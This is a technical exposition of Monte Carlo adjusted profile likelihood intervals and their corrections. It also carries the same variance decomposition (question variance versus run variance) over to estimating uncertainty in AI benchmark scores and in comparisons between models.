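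In the polio example, the parameter is the logarithm of the reporting rate of paralytic polio before vaccination, so its standard errors are roughly percentages of the rate. The 95% interval is about ±7%, and with an exact likelihood it would be about ±2.5%. If the Monte Carlo variance is inversely proportional to computing time, reducing the Monte Carlo error to the size of the statistical error would take more than six times the 7,200 core-hours already spent. Ionides and colleagues suggest that an analyst might prefer to spend that time on other parameters or models. An interval of ±7% may be precise enough for the scientific question, and the two standard errors show how much narrower more computing could make it.

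For measles, they simulated data from a model fitted to 20 cities in the United Kingdom and then estimated the contact rate within each city. The profile had only five distinct parameter values, and with the default span, nearly all the weight at the maximum fell on three of them. This made the fit unstable, so they increased the span, λ, to 1. The Monte Carlo error was more than five times the statistical error, so most of the information in the data was lost.

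Ionides and colleagues also say that the method has failed if SE_mc is both much larger than SE_stat and too large for the scientific purpose. The measles profile clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how precisely someone needs to know the contact rate.

### Coverage in the toy study

Ionides and colleagues measured coverage on the toy model with 50 observations and only three draws per observation. Nominal 95% MCAP intervals contained the true φ in 93.4% of simulated data sets, compared with 94.3% for the exact profile. Each percentage has a standard error of 0.2 points, so the difference is probably real but small. The exact profile's coverage is also below 95% because the cutoff of 1.92 is a large-sample approximation.

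The MCAP intervals were on average 12.5% wider than the exact ones. On a quadratic profile, that corresponds to a cutoff of about 2.43. If all the extra width came from the higher cutoff, then smoothing the points and keeping the cutoff at 1.92 would have given about 90% coverage. Smoothing therefore removes much of the shortfall in coverage in this example, and the adjustment removes most of the rest.

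Ionides, Breto and colleagues (2017), in *Supplementary Text from Monte Carlo profile confidence intervals for dynamic systems*, also compared MCAP with intervals from observed Fisher information and from a bootstrap, which refits the model to many artificial data sets. The profile intervals compared well on width for a given coverage and computing effort. All of this evidence comes from one model with independent observations and a single parameter of interest, so results could differ for a time series with a dozen interacting parameters.

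### What the interval assumes

The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- The profile is close to quadratic around its maximum. In the polio example it is visibly asymmetric, because a higher reporting rate can be offset by less transmission, whereas a much lower one cannot explain the number of recorded cases. The smoothed profile follows this asymmetry, but the cutoff still comes from a parabola, which peaks at a different place.
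- The errors at different points are independent and have the same variance. Reusing one random seed across the profile breaks this assumption. If the noise varies along the profile, the analyst can model the unequal variances instead.
- The Monte Carlo bias is nearly constant over the relevant range. MCAP corrects for noise but not for a bias that slopes or bends.
- The data are a draw from the model. SE_stat comes entirely from the curvature of the likelihood, which gives the right standard error only if the model describes the variation in the data correctly.

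Using the law of total variance also relies on the approximation that the Monte Carlo error would be about the same for other data sets from the same model. Park later developed a different method that uses one model for both the statistical and the simulation randomness in the log likelihood estimates.

Ionides and colleagues recommend checking coverage by simulation at a chosen parameter value, such as the estimate. This is easy for the toy model. For the HIV profile, a hundred repetitions at ten days each would take almost three years on the 500 cores. The check is therefore hardest to do in the large problems they designed the method for.

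### Recent use and software

Yang and colleagues used MCAP in a study of *Daphnia*, a genus of small freshwater crustaceans. The data came from an experiment in which a native and an invasive species shared buckets of water with an alga that they eat and a fungus that infects them. The experimenters sampled each bucket ten times over 52 days. Yang and colleagues fitted the model on one 36-core machine, and the log likelihood estimates had a standard error of 0.35. In a design like the worked example, adjusting for noise that small would barely change the cutoff.

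Some of their intervals have no upper limit. The interval for the invasive species' birth rate per unit of food runs from 174 to infinity. The animals filter water for food, and the interval for the product of the birth rate and the filtering rate runs only from 0.045 to 0.069. Births in the model depend on this product, so a higher birth rate with slower filtering fits the data almost as well. A profile shows this tradeoff because the analyst refits all other parameters at every point.

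Better ways of maximizing the likelihood also narrow the intervals, because they reduce the scatter of the points. *Iterating marginalized Bayes maps for likelihood maximization* (2025) describes a version of iterated filtering for panels of time series. On British measles data, its log likelihoods varied consistently less between searches than those of the earlier algorithm. *Automatic Differentiation for Inference on Partially Observed Markov Process Models* (Tan, Abkemeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with iterated filtering and then refines the result with gradients from a particle filter. This combination beat iterated filtering alone on a cholera model and on a *Daphnia* model with 38 parameters.

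The R package pomp, *Statistical Inference for Partially Observed Markov Processes* by King, Ionides and Bretó (2026), still includes MCAP in version 6.5.1.0, dated 22 November 2026. According to the manual page, *Monte Carlo adjusted profile* by Ionides, the function takes only the profile log likelihoods and the matching parameter values, and defaults to a 95% confidence level and a span of 0.75. An analyst can therefore apply it to a noisy profile from any source, without the model or the data.

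The Python library pypomp follows the same steps, and its source code shows two limits. It looks for the ends of the interval only between the smallest and largest parameter values supplied. If the smoothed profile has not dropped by δ at one of these values, the reported interval stops there, and the analyst has to add points further out. The code also calculates a cutoff when the fitted parabola curves upward, even though a is then negative and SE_stat is undefined. Because a multiplies SE_mc² in the formula for δ, that cutoff is below 1.92, and more Monte Carlo error lowers it further.

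## When the adjusted interval is too narrow or covers the wrong value

MCAP estimates the statistical error from the curvature of a parabola fitted to noisy log likelihoods. This works if, apart from noise, the parabola has the same curvature as the exact log likelihood. Park, a co-author of the original MCAP paper, later argued that in general the two curvatures differ, because the noisy points scatter around a curve other than the exact log likelihood.

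### The curve behind the noisy points

That curve is μ(θ), the average of the estimated log likelihood over repeated simulations with the same data. Taking the logarithm biases the estimate downward, so μ lies at or below the exact log likelihood ℓ, and only more draws per point narrow the gap. Ionides and colleagues assumed that this gap is nearly constant. Park drops that assumption and works out the statistical properties of μ itself.

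For an exact log likelihood under a correct model, Fisher information is both the average curvature and the variance of the slope at the true parameter value. For a single patient in the drug example, with θ = 0.7, the slope is 1/0.7 if the patient responds and −1/0.3 if not. The variance of the slope and the average curvature are both 1/(0.7 × 0.3) = 4.76.

The variance of the log likelihood's slope equals its average curvature because the probabilities of all possible data sets add up to 1 at every θ. The exponential of μ need not add up to 1, so the variance of μ's slope and its average curvature can differ. Park calls these two quantities, per observation, K₁ and K₂.

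The main test case is a model of counts. Each count y has its own latent rate, which comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, and the count is Poisson with that rate. The true λ is 1, and the likelihood estimate uses a single draw of the rate for each count. Apart from constants, one count contributes

to μ: −1/λ − y log λ

to ℓ: log λ − (y + 1) log(1 + λ)

At λ = 1, the first expression has slope 1 − y and the second has slope (1 − y)/2. The counts have a variance of 2, so the slopes have variances of 2 and 1/2. The average curvatures are 1 and 1/2, so K₁ = 2 and K₂ = 1, while the Fisher information is 1/2. Near its peak, μ is roughly twice the exact log likelihood. The doubling leaves the peak at one over the average count but also doubles the curvature, so the data look more informative than they are.

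### The corrected standard error

Let θ* be the value that maximizes μ on average over data sets. For any one data set, the slope of μ at θ* is a random number with mean zero and variance NK₁, and the curvature is close to NK₂. The peak therefore lies at a distance of slope/(NK₂) from θ*, and its variance is NK₁/(NK₂)². Adding the Monte Carlo error gives

SE_total² = K₁/(NK₂²) + SE_mc²

Statisticians call the first term a sandwich variance, because with several parameters the matrix K₁ stands between two copies of the inverse of K₂. MCAP uses 1/(NK₂) instead, which is correct only if K₁ = K₂. For 1,000 counts, the correct statistical error is √(2/1,000) = 0.045, the same as for the exact likelihood. MCAP would give √(1/1,000) = 0.032.

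The MCAP cutoff changes accordingly. Repeating its derivation with the corrected variance gives

δ = 1.92 × (K₁/K₂ + NK₂ × SE_mc²)

In the count model, the cutoff should be 3.84 even without Monte Carlo error. Park tests each parameter value against the fitted parabola and keeps the values that pass, rather than adjusting the cutoff in this way. The test avoids the delta method, which is unreliable when the curvature is uncertain. If the curvature is completely lost in noise, the corresponding interval for the peak of μ can cover the whole number line.

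### Estimating K₁ from blocks of data

The fitted curvature divided by N gives an estimate of K₂. K₁ is harder to estimate because one data set has only one slope. Park obtains more slopes by dividing the data into blocks that are nearly independent of one another, such as long consecutive stretches of a time series. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a parameter value near the peak.
2. For each block, add up the log likelihoods of its observations at every simulated parameter value, and fit a parabola to the sums. This takes no new simulations, because a particle filter produces a separate figure for each observation.
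3. Take the slope of each block's parabola at the chosen value, and calculate the variance of the slopes, scaled to one observation.
4. Subtract the part of that variance that comes from simulation noise, which the analyst can calculate from the scatter of the points around the overall parabola.

The last step uses the law of total variance again. In the count model, with 401 points between 0.8 and 1.2 and each count as its own block, the variance of the slopes should be about 2.73. Subtracting the 0.73 due to simulation noise leaves the correct value of 2.

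A real time series yields far fewer blocks. With 20 blocks, the estimated variance of the slopes is uncertain by about a third. The blocks must also resemble one another, which is doubtful for an epidemic that spans the start of vaccination. Evaluations with related test questions have a similar problem, because each block has to be a group of questions. One could instead simulate many new data sets from the fitted model and measure how much the slope varies between them. Park advises against this because each data set needs its own simulations, and because the result can be wrong if the model is wrong.

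### Coverage in the count model and beyond

Park generated 10,000 data sets from the count model and computed intervals with both methods. The table shows the percentage of intervals that contained the true λ.

| Nominal level | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected method | 77.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| MCAP | 45.3 | 54.9 | 63.0 |

Random error in these percentages is at most about one point, so the difference between the methods is not due to chance. But the wrong curvature explains only part of that difference. An interval too narrow by a factor of √2 extends 1.39 correct standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, which gives 83% coverage, not 63%.

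The rest probably comes from noise in the fitted curvature. With one draw per count, each point on the curve has a standard deviation of more than 60 log units, while μ drops by less than 30 between its peak and the ends of the range. Even with equal weight on all 401 points, the standard error of the curvature would be about half the curvature. MCAP's default span gives weight to fewer points, which makes the estimate noisier. MCAP calculates the statistical error directly from the estimated curvature and doesn't allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

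Even with the correction, the nominal 5% test rejected the true λ in 7% of the data sets, which agrees with the 93.2% coverage in the table. Some of the excess rejections come from error in estimating K₁, since using the exact K₁ reduced the test's bias but did not eliminate it.

A second experiment used 1,000 data sets of 500 observations each, from a model of stock returns in which volatility changes over time. With 100 simulated copies in the particle filter, nominal 95% MCAP intervals covered the model's two parameters 94.3% and 94.6% of the time. With ten copies, coverage fell to 84.8% and 83.5%. The corrected method had coverage of 95.4% and 92.4% with ten copies, so it can work with a much cruder likelihood estimate.

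The objection is therefore correct in principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on the model and the number of draws. In the MCAP paper's coverage study, three draws per observation were enough for 93.4% coverage. An analyst can check for the problem by repeating part of the profile with several times as many draws. If the fitted curvature changes by more than its noise can explain, K₂ is not yet close to the Fisher information.

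### The value the estimate converges to

In the count model, the interval has the wrong width but the right center, while in other models the center is wrong too. The value θ* maximizes μ on average over data sets, and Park calls it the *simulation-based proxy* for the true parameter. If the number of draws per observation stays fixed, the estimate converges to this proxy as the data grow. The proxy equals the true value if the bias of the log likelihood is the same at every θ, and sometimes even when the bias varies with θ, as in the count model.

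Suppose an instrument measures a latent quantity with variance 1 and adds an error whose variance ψ is unknown but is also 1. With one draw per observation, the analyst compares each measurement with a simulated latent value that is independent of the actual one. The average squared difference is 3, the sum of the variances of the actual latent value, the simulated value, and the measurement error. The analyst counts all of it as measurement error, so the proxy for ψ is 3 rather than 1.

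With 800 observations, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% interval runs from about 2.8 to 3.2, even if the analyst removes all the Monte Carlo noise from the curve. The sandwich variance gives this interval the correct width for a proxy of 3, and more data only narrow it around 3. If the measurement error is known but the latent quantity's variance is not, the proxy is zero, because any spread in the simulated values increases the average squared difference.

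Park derives a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true value. The limit assumes that, within a distance d of the proxy, the average bias of the log likelihood is at most B and the averages of μ and ℓ are both quadratic. If the average of μ has curvature C, and Cd² is at least 2B, then the proxy is within 2B/(Cd) of the true value. For example, if the bias is at most 2.5 log units within ten standard errors of the proxy (counting 1/√C as one standard error), the proxy is at most half a standard error from the true value. The limit is hard to apply because B is hard to estimate.

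### How the noise can grow while the estimate stays efficient

More draws per observation reduce both problems. The proof by Ning and colleagues that the number of draws has to grow faster than √N extends local asymptotic normality, which describes the log likelihood within a distance of about 1/√N of the true parameter:

ℓ(θ + t/√N) − ℓ(θ) ≈ tS − It²/2

Here I is the Fisher information per observation, and S is a normal variable with mean zero and variance I. *Rescaled* local asymptotic normality adds a description over the wider distance of 1/N^(1/4):

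ℓ(θ + t/N^(1/4)) − ℓ(θ) = N^(1/4) tS − √N It²/2 + N^(1/4) qt³ + remainder

where q is a constant and the remainder stays bounded. On this scale the quadratic term grows like √N and the cubic term only like N^(1/4), so the curve looks more and more like a parabola as the data accumulate.

The variance of the noise at each point is proportional to N/J. If the points extend over a distance of 1/N^(1/4), the variance of the fitted slope is proportional to √N × N/J. Dividing by the square of the curvature, which is proportional to N², gives

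SE_mc² ∝ 1/(J√N)

SE_stat² ∝ 1/N

SE_mc²/SE_stat² ∝ √N/J

Suppose J = N^(3/4) and all the constants are 1. With 10,000 observations and 1,000 draws for each, the noise has a variance of 10 and the ratio is 0.1. With 100 million observations and a million draws for each, the variance rises to 100 but the ratio falls to 0.01. As N grows, the individual log likelihoods become less accurate, but the estimate loses less precision to simulation.

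Ning and colleagues proved that if J grows at any rate between √N and N, the estimate is efficient, meaning that for large N its variance is the same as that of exact maximum likelihood, the smallest a well-behaved estimator can have. The shift caused by the bias of the log likelihood is negligible. The bias in the curvature also shrinks, so in this limit K₁ and K₂ both approach the Fisher information and Park's corrections become unnecessary. This requires a little over N^(3/2) simulations per point, or about a billion for a million observations.

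The proof requires independent observations, a single parameter, and a correct and smooth model. The square root of the model's probability density must have four derivatives with respect to the parameter, and the slope of the log density must have a finite sixth moment.

### What the interval covers when the model is wrong

Sung and Geyer (2007), in *Monte Carlo Likelihood Inference for Missing Data Models*, show what the estimate converges to as both the data and the simulation draws grow, without assuming that the model is correct. It converges to the parameter value that brings the model closest to the true distribution in *Kullback–Leibler distance*, which is the average, over real data, of the log of the ratio of the true density to the model's density. Minimizing this distance is the same as maximizing the average log likelihood.

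In their method, all N observations share the same J draws of the latent variable. For one parameter, the estimate is approximately normal around the closest value, with variance

V/(NH²) + W/(JH²)

V is the variance of the slope of the exact log likelihood for one observation, H is its average curvature, and W is the variance that a single simulation draw adds to the slope. The first term is the sandwich variance of the exact maximum likelihood estimator. The second is the Monte Carlo error, which more data do not reduce because every observation depends on the same draws. The result holds regardless of how fast N and J grow relative to each other.

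V and H are the counterparts for ℓ of Park's K₁ and K₂, which are defined for μ. Under a correct model, V and H both equal the Fisher information, so they differ only if the model is wrong. K₁ and K₂ can differ even under a correct model if the simulation is crude.

Shared draws, like a fixed seed, leave no scatter for MCAP to use, so Sung and Geyer estimate W from the draws themselves. They tested the theory on a model of yes-or-no responses, with 500 observations and 100 draws so that the two terms were about equal. A region meant to contain 95% of the estimates contained 92 out of 100. On data from a salamander mating experiment, where each observation has 20 latent variables, the method did not work well even with ten million draws, as the large standard errors showed.

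*Asymptotics of maximum likelihood estimators based on Markov chain Monte Carlo methods* (Miasojedow, Niemiro and Rejchel, 2018) extends the theorem to draws from a Markov chain, in which each draw depends on the one before. The formula stays the same, but W includes the covariances between draws. If the correlation between successive draws is 0.9 and falls geometrically as draws get further apart, W is 19 times as large as for independent draws.

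A sandwich variance corrects the width of an interval under a wrong model, but the interval still covers the closest parameter value, which may not answer the analyst's question. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 counts like the ones above, overlooks the latent rates, and fits a plain Poisson distribution to estimate how often a count is zero. The closest Poisson distribution has the correct mean, 1. The usual standard error is too small because the counts have a variance of 2 instead of 1. The sandwich variance corrects this, and the 95% interval for the mean then typically runs from 0.91 to 1.09.

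In a Poisson distribution with mean 1, 37% of counts are zero, and the interval for the mean translates into 34% to 40% for the share of zeros. In the actual distribution, half the counts are zero. The interval has the correct coverage for the share of zeros in the closest Poisson distribution, but not for the actual share. More data or more simulation would not move the interval towards 50%.

Comparing the data with the fitted model would reveal the error here, since about 500 of the 1,000 counts are zero and the model predicts about 370. When no such simple check is available, Sung and Geyer suggest simulating data from a more realistic model and fitting the simpler one to them. Because the analyst knows the correct answer for the simulated data, they can see how far the simpler model's closest value is from it.

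## Question variance and run variance in an average score

An average score doesn't need the curve fitting that a noisy log likelihood requires, but its parts correspond closely to those of a simulated likelihood.

| Simulated likelihood | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Observations (N) | Questions (N) |
| Simulation draws per observation (J) | Runs per question (R) |
| Exact likelihood of one observation | Success probability pᵢ on one question |
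| Estimate from the exact likelihood | Benchmark accuracy |
| True parameter value | Generalized accuracy |
| Monte Carlo error | Error from sampling the runs |
| Statistical error | Error from sampling the questions |

Benchmark accuracy fits this scheme well. For a given model, it is a fixed number, the average of the success probabilities pᵢ over the suite's N questions. The share of a question's R runs that pass estimates pᵢ, with an error that shrinks towards zero as R grows, so the runs are Monte Carlo draws in the ordinary sense. They are easier to handle than the draws used to estimate a log likelihood, because the score involves no logarithm, which would introduce bias. Each share is an unbiased estimate of pᵢ, so the average score is unbiased even with one run per question.

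But the runs are also data about the system under test, because that system produces them. An epidemiologist can switch to a better particle filter without changing the exact likelihood, whereas an evaluator who changes how the model samples its answers also changes the success probabilities, and therefore what the score estimates.

### Two variances for the same score

The grade on one run of question i, 1 or 0, equals pᵢ plus an error with mean zero and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The score is therefore

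score = average of the N success probabilities + average of the N × R run errors

If the suite is fixed, the first average is a constant. The variance of the second is the average variance of a single error, divided by the number of errors. That average variance is the run variance μ_w, so for benchmark accuracy

Var(score) = μ_w/(NR)

For generalized accuracy, the questions are random draws from a wider population, and the first average varies too. Its variance is σ_b²/N, where the question variance σ_b² is the variance of the success probabilities across questions. The law of total variance adds the two parts:

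Var(score) = σ_b²/N + μ_w/(NR) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N

Here μ_w is an average over the population instead of the suite. More runs reduce only the second part, while more questions reduce both. Both formulas assume that the runs on a question are independent, and the second formula also assumes that the questions are independent.

The decomposition is a textbook result. Zhou and colleagues trace it to generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, and Wang credits Miller with applying it to language models.

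For pass-or-fail grades, the two variances always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the expected score, so the score determines their sum but not how it splits. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid, so the two variances add up to about 0.14 on each task. The models were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another, so the table task has less run variance and more question variance. Extra runs would therefore improve the estimate of generalized accuracy more on the logic task.

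### Why the run noise should not go in twice

Miller recommends calculating the standard error for generalized accuracy by first averaging the runs on each question. The standard error is then √(s²/N), where s² is the sample variance of the N question averages.

The question averages differ because the questions vary in difficulty and because each average rests on only R runs. The expected value of s² is therefore σ_b² + μ_w/R, which is the expression in the formula for generalized accuracy. Suppose the model passes every question with probability 0.5 and R = 4. The questions are equally difficult, but their averages will still scatter between 0 and 1 with a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625. All of this variance is run noise, and s² includes it.

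An evaluator who copied the MCAP formula, SE_total² = SE_mc² + SE_stat², would add μ_w/(NR) to s²/N and count the run noise twice. Ionides and colleagues have to add the Monte Carlo error because they estimate the statistical error from the curvature of the fitted parabola. Noise in the points makes the curvature estimate less precise, but it does not systematically add the Monte Carlo variance to the statistical variance.

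An epidemiologist with a simulated estimate from each of 200 independent outbreaks could use the spread of those estimates instead of the curvature. That spread would already include the simulation error. An evaluation resembles this case because each question is a small replication of the study. Park's method of estimating variance from blocks of data also includes the simulation error in its estimate, so its last step subtracts that error.

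The MCAP formula holds if SE_stat² stands for σ_b²/N alone. But to estimate σ_b², the evaluator has to subtract μ_w/R from s², and adding the Monte Carlo error then only restores what was subtracted.

A common resampling method, the two-level bootstrap, makes part of this mistake. It randomly draws questions from the suite, with replacement, and then runs within each chosen question, repeating this many times to see how much the score varies. The question averages already include run noise, so the second step adds about (R − 1)/R of it again. Zhou and colleagues discuss this flaw in their own procedure. In simulations matched to three of their models, the second step widened the intervals by 0.3% to 4.8%. The wider intervals covered generalized accuracy in 94.9% to 95.6% of simulated data sets, compared with 93.5% to 94.8% without the second step. With 99 questions, this type of bootstrap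 otherwise gives intervals that are slightly too narrow, so the two errors roughly cancelled. They would not cancel with more run noise, and in the example below the second step would make the interval 12% too wide.

### 200 questions with four runs each

Suppose that a suite has 200 questions, that the model attempts each one four times, and that its success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question variance is then 1/12, and the run variance is the average of p − p², which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The standard errors are

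generalized accuracy: √((1/12 + 1/24)/200) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

benchmark accuracy: √((1/6)/800) = 0.0144, or 1.44 points

Treating the 800 grades as 800 independent observations gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/800) = 0.0177, or 1.77 points. This pooled standard error, whose square is (σ_b² + μ_w)/(NR), is wrong for both targets. For benchmark accuracy, it should not include the question variance σ_b². For generalized accuracy, it divides the question variance by 800 although there are 200 questions. It would be correct for 800 different questions with one run each.

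A nominal 95% interval from the pooled figure would cover generalized accuracy about 83% of the time and benchmark accuracy about 98%. Adding the run noise twice would make the interval for generalized accuracy too wide, with a standard error of 2.89 points and coverage of about 98%.

The next table gives the standard errors, in points, for other numbers of runs.

| Runs per question | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | All runs pooled |
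|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 2.89 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 2.89 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.44 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Unlimited | 2.04 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling is harmless for generalized accuracy when each question is run once. The pooled uncertainty estimate becomes more misleading as the number of runs per question (R) grows, because it falls towards zero while the uncertainty about new questions does not.

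Miller uses the same even spread of success probabilities to show how quickly the benefit of repeated runs shrinks. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the variance for generalized accuracy by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The general advice is to repeat runs only until μ_w/R is much smaller than σ_b².

Evaluation software can produce either standard error, depending on its settings. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), averages the repeated runs of each question by default before it calculates the standard error. If an evaluator turns this averaging off, every run enters the calculation as a separate score, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. In the example, this would lower the reported standard error from 2.5 to 1.77 points with no change in the data.

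The default standard error is right only for generalized accuracy. NIST found that this kind of standard error made intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

### Estimating the two variances

The interval for benchmark accuracy requires an estimate of μ_w, which takes at least two runs per question. If a question averages p̂ over R runs, p̂(1 − p̂) tends to underestimate its run variance because p̂ is calculated from the same runs. Multiplying by R/(R − 1) removes this bias. For example, a question with three passes in four runs has an estimated run variance of 4/3 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25. Averaging these estimates over all questions gives the estimate of μ_w.

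The estimate of σ_b² is then s² − μ_w/R. The subtraction matters most when σ_b² is small compared with μ_w. Wang tested the corresponding correction for differences between models on MATH500, a suite of 500 mathematics problems, using five runs per problem. Without the correction, the typical error in the estimated question variance was about 70%, even in simulated suites of 2,000 problems. Adding questions does not reduce the bias, because it comes from the limited number of runs per question.

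Many reports instead give the standard deviation of the total score across a few complete runs. This estimates √(μ_w/N), the run noise of a single pass through the suite, but does so poorly because it uses only R total scores. Wang compares the two methods for 100 questions, five runs and success probabilities of 0.5. The estimate from whole-run scores has about 500 times the variance of the one from question-level grades, and is typically off by about 70% rather than 3%.

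A standard deviation estimated from three runs, as in *Jais 3*, is uncertain by about 50%. *DecoyCount* reduces this to about 12% by pooling three repeats from each of 18 combinations of model and condition. The pooled standard deviation is 0.70 points, so two single runs have to differ by 1.93 points to count as different. But pooling assumes similar noise in every combination, and Kimi-k3 was the noisiest model in every condition. The required difference also ranged from 1.57 to 2.22 points between conditions.

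Almost 90% of the results in *Jais 3* varied by less than one point between runs. The most variable benchmark, AA-LCR-Ar, had 100 questions and an average standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs. The mean of three runs estimates benchmark accuracy with a standard error of 1.8 points. If the grades were pass or fail and a model scored 60%, the run variance would be about 0.096 and the question variance about 0.144. The same mean would estimate generalized accuracy with a standard error of 4.2 points, more than twice as large.

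### Why lowering the temperature is not a remedy

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable next word, so repeated runs should agree and μ_w should be close to zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature.

One of Miller's two examples is a true-or-false test in which the success probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly the questions with success probabilities above one half and always gets the rest wrong. The run variance falls from 1/6 to 0, but the question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question, the variance of the score is therefore the same at both temperatures. With four runs on each of 200 questions, the standard error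 for generalized accuracy is 2.5 points at temperature 1 but 3.54 points at temperature 0, where repeated runs don't reduce it because they all give the same answers.

In the other example, the success probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 raises the expected score from 67% to 75% and makes the question variance about five times as large. The evaluator is then no longer estimating the expected score at temperature 1.

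*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally. It treats questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs as random components, whose effect shrinks as the evaluator averages over more of them. Temperature and scoring method are fixed choices, and their effect shrinks only if the evaluator averages over several temperatures or methods. If the evaluator doesn't, the paper recommends reporting how much the result depends on these choices.

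Fixing the random seed leaves the expected score unchanged, as Wang notes, and makes the result repeatable only for the exact same model. As with a simulated likelihood, the repeatable result still contains the error of that particular set of draws.

For some tests, an evaluator can remove the run noise without changing the target. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability it assigns to the correct letter is pᵢ. Miller recommends using this probability as the score, which sets the run variance to zero and leaves the question variance unchanged. This corresponds to having an exact likelihood. The method does not work when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning the model sampled.

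### How much repetition helps on real programming problems

Zhou and colleagues measured both variances on their 99 LeetCode problems. The table covers three of the 16 models under the more detailed of the two prompts and gives the full widths of three nominal 95% intervals in points. The last column gives the most that unlimited runs could narrow a single-run interval for generalized accuracy.

| Model | Score | σ_b² | μ_w | Pooled | Generalized | Benchmark | Most narrowing |
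|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.090 | 0.064 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.188 | 0.055 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 | 12% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.218 | 0.011 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 2% |

Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the pooled interval was too narrow for generalized accuracy by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for benchmark accuracy by a median factor of 1.96. In simulations, where the true values were known, nominal 95% pooled intervals covered generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time and benchmark accuracy almost always.

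By the variance formula, going from one run to infinitely many divides the variance by 1 + μ_w/σ_b². The median model had a factor of 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow its interval by 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. In the example with 200 questions, the factor is 3, so the interval could narrow by 42%. The factors differ because the success probabilities are distributed differently. On average, the models got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the LeetCode problems, so few problems had an uncertain result.

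The correct intervals also leave most of the ranking unsettled. Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the one ranked just below it and found no significant difference at the 95% level in 12 of the 15 pairs. One of these pairs is Qwen-Plus, at 63.6%, and GPT-4.1, at 59.6%. The two do differ significantly in benchmark accuracy, however. Their run variances are 0.057 and 0.055, so with 495 runs each, the standard error of the difference is √((0.057 + 0.055)/495), or 1.5 points, and the observed difference is 4.0 points. Qwen-Plus was better on these 99 problems, but the data do not show that it would be better on other problems of the same kind.

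If repetition gains so little precision, the money may be better spent on new questions. Suppose that each question costs c_p to write and check, and each run costs c_g. A budget then buys fewer questions as R goes up, and the variance for a given budget is proportional to

(σ_b² + μ_w/R) × (c_p + R c_g)

This is smallest at

R = √(μ_w c_p/(σ_b² c_g))

If new questions are free, one run per question is best. With the variances that Zhou and colleagues measured, a second run becomes worthwhile when a question costs several times as much as a run, and five runs are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much. The optimum is fairly flat, so even when a question costs about 880 times as much as a run, using five runs instead of the optimal 16 makes the interval only 1.3% wider.

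Their main reason for repeating runs is to estimate the two variances, which a single run per question can't separate. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per question, though this gives only a rough estimate. With two runs on each of the 99 problems, the 95% interval for the factor 1 + μ_w/σ_b² had a median width of 0.54, which is large compared with the median factor of 1.34.

These figures apply to one benchmark, run at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. Evaluations that sample many attempts often use temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, at which Zhou and colleagues expect more run variance. A suite with more problems of medium difficulty would also have more run variance for repeated runs to reduce.

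### Comparing two models on the same questions

Wang measured the noise in differences between models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that run noise is usually larger than question noise, so averaging over runs helps a great deal. The conclusions differ mainly because Wang compares models question by question.

If models A and B answer the same N questions, R times each, the variance of the difference between their scores is

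(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B) + (μ_A + μ_B)/R)/N

where σ² and μ are the question and run variances of each model. The covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same questions hard. A suite that happens to contain many hard questions then lowers both scores, and most of this effect drops out of the difference. The run errors of the two models are independent, so none of the run noise cancels.

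To estimate the variance of the difference between two models' scores, the evaluator subtracts one model's average from the other's on each question, takes the sample variance of the N differences, and divides by N. The result again includes the run noise of both models. For benchmark accuracy, pairing makes no difference because the error does not include question variance.

When the two models have the same variances, and their success probabilities have correlation ρ, the formula becomes

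2 × (σ_b²(1 − ρ) + μ_w/R)/N

Pairing multiplies the question variance by 1 − ρ, so the ratio of run variance to question variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.5 in the example with 200 questions, and there are four runs per question, the standard error of the difference is 2.89 points with pairing and 3.54 if each model answers its own random set of 200 questions. With unlimited runs, the standard errors would be 2.04 with pairing and 2.89 without.

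(Miller's own example of pairing contains a slip. For a correlation of 0.5 and no run noise, the paper has the variance falling from 1/6 to 1/9, but its formula gives 1/12, a reduction by half instead of a third. The same slip affects a later example with 198 questions. The smallest difference that an evaluator would detect 80% of the time falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points when the number of runs goes from one to ten, compared with the published 13.2 and 7.5.)

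Applied to the median LeetCode model, for which μ_w/σ_b² is 0.34, the formula gives the following limits.

| Correlation of success probabilities | Run noise relative to question noise, one run each | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or unpaired) | 0.34 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 52% |

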